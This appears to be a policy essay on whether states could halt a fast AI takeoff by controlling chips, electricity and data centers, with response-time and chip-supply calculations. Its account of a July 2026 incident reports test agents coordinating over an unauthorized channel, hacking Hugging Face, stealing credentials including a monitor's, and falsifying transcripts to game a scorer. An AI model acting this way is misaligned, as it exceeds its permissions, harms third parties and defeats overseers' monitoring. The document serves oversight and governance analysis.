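# Control of chips, electricity and data centers as a way to stop a fast AI takeoff

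## Why physical inputs might let states stop a fast takeoff

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centers, large industrial buildings with their own cooling systems and high-capacity connections to the electricity grid. Because compute is physical, governments can control it in ways that do not work for software. They can count chips, restrict their export, license data centers and, in an emergency, switch the machines off. Some people conclude that a state could stop AI development within days, however fast the software was improving.

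A lever is any action on a physical input that lets an authority slow or stop AI computation, such as cutting the power to a data center or refusing to deliver new chips to it.

### Fast takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI research ability to far beyond it within days to months. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that the decisive stretch would last "weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) quotes both men and objects that where progress depends on physical experiments, no amount of intelligence can remove the time they take. But AI research is mostly digital,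 so the objection applies more to what a powerful system could do in the world than to how quickly it could become powerful.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how a fast takeoff might happen. AI systems that can do AI research act as extra researchers. They find better algorithms and training data, and the improved systems go back to work almost at once, which makes the research workforce larger and more capable. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, so the fast version of this loop runs through software. A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without needing more or better chips.

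Nobody knows whether such a loop would sustain itself on fixed compute. It did in 49 percent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Its speed is uncertain too. In an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, which leaves out bottlenecks in compute and data, progress becomes ten times faster than today about a year and a half after full automation. That is very fast, but a government would have far longer to react than in Yudkowsky's scenario.

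Ordinary politics is poorly suited to stopping a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and conclude that governments have to prepare them before a takeoff begins. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, evidence and a hearing. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but someone must still enforce them by shutting down the machines. The public can only apply pressure if it knows something is happening, and developers use their newest systems internally first, so much of the automation could happen without the public knowing.

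### Four properties of compute

The case for controlling AI hardware draws heavily on a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people).

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Its building can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But they also note that an operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite image of a building does not reveal what its chips are computing.

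Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging its network cable or power cord. A chip can also do only a limited number of calculations per second, so one user's work displaces another's. Software has neither property. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

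Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their operations per second, memory and bandwidth. This makes it possible to set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies to a model, a training run or a cluster. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one such threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

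A few companies dominate the supply chain for compute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly about policy over years. Their proposals include a chip registry, reporting duties for cloud companies, annual production quotas and a government "compute reserve" that might review its releases every six months and would not affect access to existing compute. They discuss emergency action only briefly. They say regulators could work with compute providers to shut down an offending system immediately, and they discuss chips that a regulator could disable remotely, but they describe such enforcement as highly speculative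 and its robustness as unproven. The claim that states could use compute to stop a takeoff within days therefore needs a separate argument.

The four properties also differ in importance when a state has only days to act. Supply chain concentration helps a state decide who gets chips next year, but does almost nothing about chips already running. The case for emergency control rests mostly on detectability and excludability. Quantifiability helps officials work out how many chips they have missed.

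### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeoff needs a large amount of running compute throughout.
2. Most of that compute is where a state can find it and reach it.
3. The state notices what is happening and decides to act in time.
4. Someone has both the authority and a working mechanism to stop the compute within days.
5. The residual compute, which is whatever keeps running after the state has used its levers, is too small to carry the takeoff on.

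The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. The premises are not independent, because a good register of a state's data centers would make the second, third and fourth all more likely to hold. Still, the calculation shows that the whole argument can be doubtful even when each premise is plausible.

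**Premise 1** is supported by the fact that automated researchers exist only while the chips running them are on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. This assumes future expert-level systems that cost about as much to run as today's.

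Research also uses compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as a necessary condition for an explosion that research labor can substitute well enough for compute, for instance because researchers choose and design their experiments more carefully. If labor can't replace experiments, a chip shortage would stall a takeoff, but the takeoff probably wouldn't have started anyway. Governments therefore have to worry about the cases in which AI research can get by on less experimental compute. A takeoff would still require chips in those cases, because AI labor runs on them, but the amount required may be smaller than the size of today's clusters suggests.

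**Premise 2** seems to hold at present. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. He worries that a state might reach nearly all the chips and still miss enough smuggled, stockpiled or military ones for a large training run. The premise also does not specify which state can reach the chips, and a data center in a rival's territory may be easy to find but out of reach.

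**Premise 3** depends on information that governments mostly lack. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or fail to specify what companies must report. Even the source of an open attack may be hard to identify. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis exercises by the American research institute RAND, players in a simulated National Security Council meeting had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who or what was behind it emerged as a key need. AI agents may also tamper with the evidence. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated with one another, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter their own transcripts.

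**Premise 4** requires both the legal power to order a shutdown and the means to carry it out, and an official may have one without the other. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical readiness of various controls. They rated monitoring or restriction at data centers as high, meaning that there is no technological hurdle. They rated controls built into chips and controls on consumer computers as low. These ratings are preliminary estimates of what engineers could build, so a high rating does not mean that any government has the control in place.

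**Premise 5** is arguably the weakest of the five, though it seems the safest. If a state stopped 99 percent of OpenAI's chips, the remaining 1 percent could still run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers on the estimate above, or 20,000 at the low end. Frontier companies now employ thousands. These researchers would be short of compute for experiments and could not easily train a large successor. Barnett puts the requirement for training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, compared with a few for running one copy. It is unclear how far they could get through software improvements alone.

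Time works against the premise as well. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers obtain from a given amount of compute, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base date:

effective compute = physical compute × relative algorithmic efficiency

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a shutdown left 1 percent of compute running and that trend continued, the remainder would match the original total in effective compute after a little over four years at the slow rate, and after less than fourteen months at the fast one. Progress might be much slower with so little compute, because the historical rates come from a period when compute was abundant and growing. It might also be faster if a takeoff were already under way. Large efficiency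 gains probably remain, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, in terms of computation.

### How to judge a lever

Four measures make it possible to compare levers as different as a phone call to a cloud company and a severed power line.

Response time runs from the first dangerous event to a confirmed halt and has five parts: detection, decision, order, execution and confirmation. Descriptions of a lever tend to give only the execution time, which may be seconds for a circuit breaker, but a government could easily spend days on detection and decision. Confirmation is included because an authority that cannot check whether the chips have stopped does not know whether it needs a second lever.

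A lever's reach is the share of the relevant running compute that it can stop. The residual compute in premise 5 is the part that no lever in use can stop.

A control is precise if it stops the AI system and little else. Many data centers rent their machines to a wide range of customers, so shutting one down may also take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Controls with wider reach are often less precise. Barnett treats powering off AI chips altogether as a last resort because it also ends the economic benefit of running existing models.

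Reversibility is how quickly, fully and cheaply an authority can undo an action. Turning machines back on costs less than replacing wrecked ones. Reversibility also affects response time, because an official with uncertain evidence will act sooner if the step can be undone than if it destroys equipment worth billions. A slower measure that is easy to reverse could therefore stop a takeoff earlier than a faster one that is not.

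### Stopping a model, a facility or an industry

One thing people may mean when they say a state could "shut down AI" is stopping a model, which means ending every running copy of one system, wherever it runs. This is a precise goal when all the copies are in known places. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward if a system remains inside data centers, but are unsure it is technically feasible at all once the system has spread widely across personal computers. Ending the running copies also does not delete the stored weights, and Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that nobody kept a copy.

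Shutting down a data center halts all computation there, so officials can act in an emergency without knowing which workload is dangerous. But the same model may start running again in another data center.

Production limits, compute thresholds and licensing slow an industry over months and years. A limit on chip production affects only the supply of new chips, whereas a takeoff in progress runs on the installed base, the AI chips already in place and able to run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related distinction between a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades, and an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for imposing a Halt on demand. A country could have an Off Switch without ever choosing a Halt.

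To stop a fast takeoff, a state would have to shut down many facilities at once and keep them shut down for as long as the danger lasted. If it halted only the leading developer, a competitor a few months behind could continue its own work.

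## How quickly a state must detect, decide and act

The third premise of the argument is that a state notices a takeoff and decides to stop it in time. Whether it can depends on how long the response takes and how far AI advances in the meantime. Forecasters have published estimates of how fast a takeoff would be, but there is much less evidence about how long a response would take. The best-documented case, from July 2026, involved two companies and no government.

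### The six parts of a response

response time = detection + attribution + decision + order + execution + confirmation

Detection ends when somebody able to respond sees that something is wrong. Attribution, which the earlier list of five parts left out, means working out which AI system is responsible, who is running it and on which machines. Attribution can take long enough to need its own term, though it could also count as part of detection.

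The total response time is the sum of its six parts, so the longest part largely determines it. Suppose detection takes six days, attribution takes two, and the other four parts take one day combined. A switch that cuts execution from an hour to a second still leaves the total at about nine days. A monitor that detects the problem twice as fast cuts the total to six.

A state can sometimes act without first identifying which data center hosts the dangerous system, by shutting down every one that might. But that also stops a lot of harmless work, which makes the decision harder.

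### How fast a takeoff might be

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, written by Davidson and Houlden (2025) for the research organization Forethought, models what happens once AI systems can do all of AI research, counting only the gains from better software. They gave a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers called the estimates of that limit especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would put more probability on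 very dramatic explosions.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from an earlier point, when AI can replace a developer's entire coding staff, to the arrival of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30 percent chance that this transition takes less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it takes less than three. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. He raised both numbers partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and partly because developers with abundant AI labor could move to research that needs less compute.

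In this model, a fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The main driver is "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI systems gain taste faster than good ideas become scarce, the loop can run without more chips. Otherwise, the acceleration stops until the developer gets more compute. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo considers the model the best available but trusts its estimates of a takeoff's speed less than its estimates of when one might begin.

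These are forecasts, and arguably nobody has yet measured an acceleration of this kind. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that many AI researchers say AI speeds up their work, but called the size of the effect unclear. It had also just made its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. Only some of the parameters in its model rest on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points to one parameter that can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether AI systems find it progressively easier to double the length of the tasks they can complete. Faster progress on benchmarks wouldn't show that AI is speeding up research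 either, because developers have also been adding chips and staff.

Even the fast forecasts describe a takeoff that lasts months rather than hours. A state that recognized such a takeoff at its beginning would probably have time to act, but the danger is that the state will notice late.

### What a delay costs

Let *k* be the pace of AI progress as a multiple of today's pace. A delay of *D* days then costs

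lost time = *k* × *D* days of ordinary progress.

A nine-day delay allows 27 days' worth of ordinary progress at *k* = 3 and 90 days' worth at *k* = 10. These values of *k* match the averages in Davidson and Houlden's forecast, in which three or ten years of progress happen in one year.

The formula assumes a constant pace. If the pace starts at *k* = 10 and doubles every 30 days, a nine-day delay allows about 100 days' worth of AI progress instead of the 90 the formula gives, so the formula is close enough. For a 60-day delay the difference is large, about 1,300 days instead of 600.

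Rearranging the formula gives the state's deadline. If a warning sign appears *M* days of ordinary progress before the point of danger, the state has *M*/*k* days to finish its response. A warning that would leave six months at today's pace leaves about 60 days at *k* = 3 and 18 days at *k* = 10.

Ninety days of ordinary progress would multiply the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips by 1.3 to 2.7, at the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites. A state that was nine days late would therefore face a better system running on the same chips, and could still shut them down. The system's actions during those nine days could matter more than its improvement, if it copies itself elsewhere or takes over the tools that its operators would use to stop it.

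### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the agents' full capabilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. They communicated through Artifactory, an internal server they were supposed to use only for downloading software packages. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used it as a message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

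The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from controlling a single worker process to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's machines at 16:07.

Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of this. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report, the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them during the attack. The security team cut the attackers' network access on July 13. The attack had shrunk by then because many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish.

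Hugging Face could do this without knowing who the attacker was. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had reported the attack to law enforcement and worked out that an autonomous AI system was behind it, but it did not know which model. The agents had worked from a compromised sandbox at another company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox and used them to reconstruct the attack. If a government had wanted to stop the system on July 16, it would not have known which data center to call.

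OpenAI also didn't know at first that the attacker was its own system. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realized, on July 20, that its own system was responsible, nine days after the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems on July 19, OpenAI might have found out much later.

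OpenAI's report makes it possible to time most of the steps.

| Step | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First data leak at Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decision, order and start of execution | OpenAI's alert | Responders begin stopping the test runs, July 19, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Attribution | OpenAI's alert | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, July 20 | About a day |
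| Rest of execution, and confirmation | Responders begin stopping the test runs | OpenAI shuts down the last related model it found, July 29 | About 10 days |

Detection took 97 percent of the time between the first leak and the first stopped run. Giving OpenAI's security team an instant off-switch would have removed the other 3 percent.

In the five and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

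Confirmation was also slow. By July 23 staff had reported that all workloads using this family of models were shut down. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had since identified. The last known shutdown came 18 days after the first leak. In a takeoff at *k* = 10, that delay would equal 180 days of ordinary progress, enough to use up the six-month warning in the earlier example. OpenAI may have had less reason to hurry once the attack was over, so 18 days may not be the fastest it could have managed.

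The response time could also be counted from an earlier date. On May 26 agents reached the internet for the first time, and around then an internal team saw some of them using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the period as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Counting from June 27, it took 22 days to stop the runs,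 and for most of that time the obstacle was judgment and communication. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered when they dealt with the Artifactory outage.

### What one incident can show about states

The incident shows that a leading developer can go more than a week without noticing that its own agents are attacking another company, but not how often this happens or how long a government would take. The response times depend on OpenAI's own account, since METR did not examine how the company investigated or responded.

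A state would probably be slower. OpenAI owned the logs, could read the agents' written reasoning and needed no permission to stop its own test. A government would have to get the same information from the company, then establish that it had the legal power to act. It would also be dealing with several developers at once, some perhaps in a rival country where it has no inspectors.

The agents were also fairly easy to catch. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They tried to falsify their transcripts to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, also had good reason to investigate and go public, whereas a software intelligence explosion inside one company might have no victim until it was well advanced.

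A prepared state could be faster than OpenAI was in July, though. Nobody at the company was expecting an attack like this, and some of the delay came from gaps that are easy to close. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a serious alert, any day of the week. It also used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run an open model on its own machines. Governments could run into the same problem.

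### A 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alarm. AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of its agents, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need to show that it was safe to continue.

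OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the team had then followed the 30-minute rule, there would have been no breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim about its own system after studying the attack in detail, and it is easier to build an alarm for an incident that has already happened than for the next one. Paging the team also doesn't guarantee that someone will pause the test. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

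According to the same article, another developer, Anthropic, ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had a 50% chance of catching an attack, independent of the other checks, an attack would escape all ten only about once in a thousand times. The monitor evidently tended to miss the same attacks each time, so running it again did little to help.

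### False alarms and missed alarms

The 30-minute rule is practical because pausing a test does little harm to OpenAI. Shutting down whole data centers does far more harm because it also cuts off their other customers.

Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the shutdown is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when

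*p* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss would be 100 times the cost, the state should act on a probability of just over 1 percent. An alarm for a rare event may not raise the probability that high. In an invented example, a monitor catches 90 percent of real emergencies and also goes off on 1 percent of ordinary days, and a real emergency begins on one day in 10,000. The monitor would produce three or four false alarms a year, and only about 0.9 percent of its alarms would be genuine. If a second monitor of the same quality, with unrelated errors, went off on the same day, the probability would rise to about 45 percent. It therefore matters whether somebody combines the signals, which nobody at Hugging Face did in time.

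Officials may want far more certainty than this calculation requires. A shutdown immediately harms people who can complain, but if it prevents a takeoff, officials have no visible result to show for it. An official who has ordered one needless shutdown will find the next one harder to justify. *L* is also hard to estimate for an event that has never happened, and people who doubt that fast takeoffs are possible will put it much lower than people who fear them.

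The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. If a state waits a month at *k* = 10, AI makes about 300 days of ordinary progress in that time. Evidence is worth waiting for only if it arrives quickly enough and could change the decision.

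A state can reduce the conflict by starting with a step that does little harm. It could order a two-day pause of one developer's internal research runs, leave customer services running, and renew the order only if the evidence gets stronger. Because *C* is small for such a pause, it is justified at a much lower probability than a general blackout. It would also give the state more time for attribution, provided that the paused machines include the ones running the dangerous system. Legislators could set the trigger in advance so that officials would not have to argue about the threshold during the emergency.

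## Chips already installed compared with new chip supply

Most of the best-known controls on AI hardware affect only new chips. These include the production limits mentioned earlier, export controls, limits on chipmaking equipment, a halt at the factories and bans on new data centers. Cutting off new supply stops the number of installed chips from growing but doesn't reduce it. A shutdown order, by contrast, affects chips already installed.

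Halting production at the factories stops the supply of new chips, whereas a ban on new data centers lets production continue and only limits where buyers can install the chips. Export controls mostly change who gets the chips. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a chip that a Chinese company is barred from buying probably goes to someone else. Limits on equipment, such as ASML's lithography machines, work even more slowly, because they keep factories from expanding but let them continue producing at their present rate.

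### The size of the installed base and its owners

The research organization Epoch AI estimates how many chips the five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts the totals into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025 the designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Most of the sales estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

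The total is much larger now. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means the designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, they will add another 33 million, for a total of around 53 million by the end of the year. This projection is rough, but recent sales are certainly large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything the five designers had sold by the end of 2025.

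Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. The companies that build the most advanced models own much less compute than they use. OpenAI, for instance, mostly rents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for about 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation. The United States hosts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China hosts about 10 percent.

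Shutdown orders to five American companies would cover most of the installed base. The other 29 percent came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 60 times the upper end of Barnett's estimate of what it takes to train a frontier model. However, these chips belong to many owners in many places.

### How much a halt in supply takes away

Suppose the installed base doubles every *T* months. Without any intervention, a base of size *S* grows to *S* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> after *t* months. If a state stops all additions, the base stays at *S*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>, so

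shortfall = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

If *T* is 10 months, for example, the world has 7 percent less compute after one month than it would have had otherwise, 19 percent less after three months and 56 percent less after twelve.

The right value of *T* is the doubling time of the stock. Epoch AI's most prominent growth figure, a doubling every nine months, describes the flow. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock grew faster than that in 2025. A tripling in twelve months gives

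*T* = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months.

If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate, because recent additions make up most of the stock. *T* would then approach 9.1 months. The projection for the end of 2026 implies a *T* of about 8.5 months.

| Length of halt | Shortfall, *T* = 10 months | Shortfall, *T* = 9.1 months | Shortfall, *T* = 7.6 months |
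|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 month | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| 3 months | 19% | 20% | 24% |
| 12 months | 56% | 60% | 67% |

The value of *T* makes little difference over a week. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Halting all new chip supply for those nine days would have left the world's compute less than 3 percent below what it would otherwise have been.

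A shortfall of two-thirds after a year is relative to the compute that would have existed without the halt. A developer would still have every chip it had on the day of the halt, and few of those would wear out soon, because AI hardware generally lasts for several years and most installed chips are less than two years old. Whether a takeoff could continue on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much AI research needs growing compute.

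Limits on chipmaking equipment have an even smaller effect at first. Suppose a limit immediately froze chip production at its current level, when the installed base would otherwise triple in a year. The base would keep growing, but linearly, and would be 0.4 percent below the trend after one month, 3 percent after three months and 30 percent after twelve. Real limits would take longer to have this effect, because factories could still install machines they had already received.

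### From wafer to working cluster

The calculation so far assumes that new chips stop coming online the moment a state acts. In practice many are already on their way.

AI chips are made on silicon wafers, and wafers for the most advanced designs spend months in fabrication, usually at TSMC. Testing a finished wafer and cutting it into chips takes one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is finished, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks.

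The buyer still has to put the chips into servers, connect them to one another, and supply cooling and power. Epoch AI assumes this takes one or two quarters after the sale, based on typical installation periods at cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Adding the ten weeks before the sale gives five to eight months from a finished wafer to a working chip. Chips can sit in warehouses for longer where there isn't enough electricity.

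A halt therefore has no effect on the number of running chips until the pipeline beyond it has emptied. If that takes *L* months, the shortfall is zero up to that point and afterwards

shortfall = 1 − 2<sup>−(*t* − *L*)/*T*</sup>.

With *T* = 7.6 months, the effect depends heavily on where in the pipeline a state intervenes.

| What the state stops | Delay before running compute falls behind | Shortfall after 3 months | Shortfall after 12 months |
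|---|---|---|---|
| Operators switching on new chips | None | 24% | 67% |
| Sales of finished chips | 3 to 6 months | 0% | 42–56% |
| Finished wafers leaving the factory | 5 to 8 months | 0% | 29–46% |

A ban on starting new wafers would take even longer to have an effect, because fabrication adds months. If every sale had stopped at the end of 2025, chips already delivered but not yet running could still have increased the number in operation by between a quarter and two-thirds.

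If a state halts chip production but not sales, companies can still sell the chips they have in stock. In January 2026, Nvidia's inventory across all its product lines had cost $21.4 billion to make or buy, including $8.8 billion for finished goods and $8.8 billion for partly built products. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in stock at the end of 2025, probably because the company hoped for permission to sell them in China.

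The harm to other industries also depends on which stage of chip production is stopped. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor wafers. Closing the wafer factories would therefore mostly affect other products, such as phones. Stopping packaging would affect AI chips almost exclusively, and would do so a few weeks sooner because packaging comes later in the process. But the companies that would have to stop are mostly in Asia, so the United States could not simply order them to.

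### The Texas pause and the moratorium bill

In March 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centers. In August, Texas paused approvals of grid connections. Both measures are more drastic than most earlier proposals for slowing the industry, and either could greatly affect how much compute exists in 2028, but neither would switch off chips in data centers that already have power.

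Their delay is probably longer than any in the table. A data center that needs a grid connection approved today may not open for a year or more, and sites that already have approval can continue. A developer refused a connection in Texas can also look for a site in another state or build its own power plant. The proposed moratorium is national, so it would be harder to avoid, though companies could still build abroad.

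Restricting buildings or power also limits computation only indirectly. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 40 percent a year, and Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. An operator that replaced A100s with B200s could roughly triple a site's compute without a larger grid connection. Recent data centers have less to gain from an upgrade.

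Meanwhile, the factories would keep producing chips. If buyers had nowhere to install them, they would pile up in warehouses, and once a pause ended, companies could bring them online faster than the factories could have made them. A year-long moratorium might then be followed by an unusually rapid increase in compute. Chipmakers might cut production instead if they expected the pause to last.

### When supply controls matter

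Supply controls are much more powerful if a takeoff lasts years. Eli Lifland forecasts a 40 percent chance that the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes three years or longer. If the installed base would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a halt in supply would leave it about 94 percent smaller after three years than it would have been, or about 88 percent smaller if chips in the pipeline delayed the effect by eight months. That might be enough to stall research that depends on ever larger experiments. These figures assume that the halt covers every major producer. Huawei has its own manufacturing chain and made roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, a share that would grow quickly if everyone else stopped.

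A state can also use supply controls before a takeoff begins. If the installed base is tripling every year, halting supply a year earlier leaves developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have when the takeoff starts. They could run fewer automated researchers and experiments, which might delay the takeoff. A smaller base is also easier to shut down, because there are fewer sites to find. But governments would have to accept the economic cost before anyone could be sure of the danger, and the benefit shrinks if better algorithms make up for the missing chips.

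Supply controls matter even in a takeoff that lasts weeks if the state has already shut down the chips already installed. If a state switched off every existing AI data center but let companies open new ones, compute equal to 1 percent of the old total would come online in three or four days, and 10 percent in about five weeks. After one doubling time, *T*, of eight or nine months, the world would have as much running compute as before the shutdown. By the earlier estimate for OpenAI, 1 percent of a large developer's chips could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, so even the first few days of new supply could matter.

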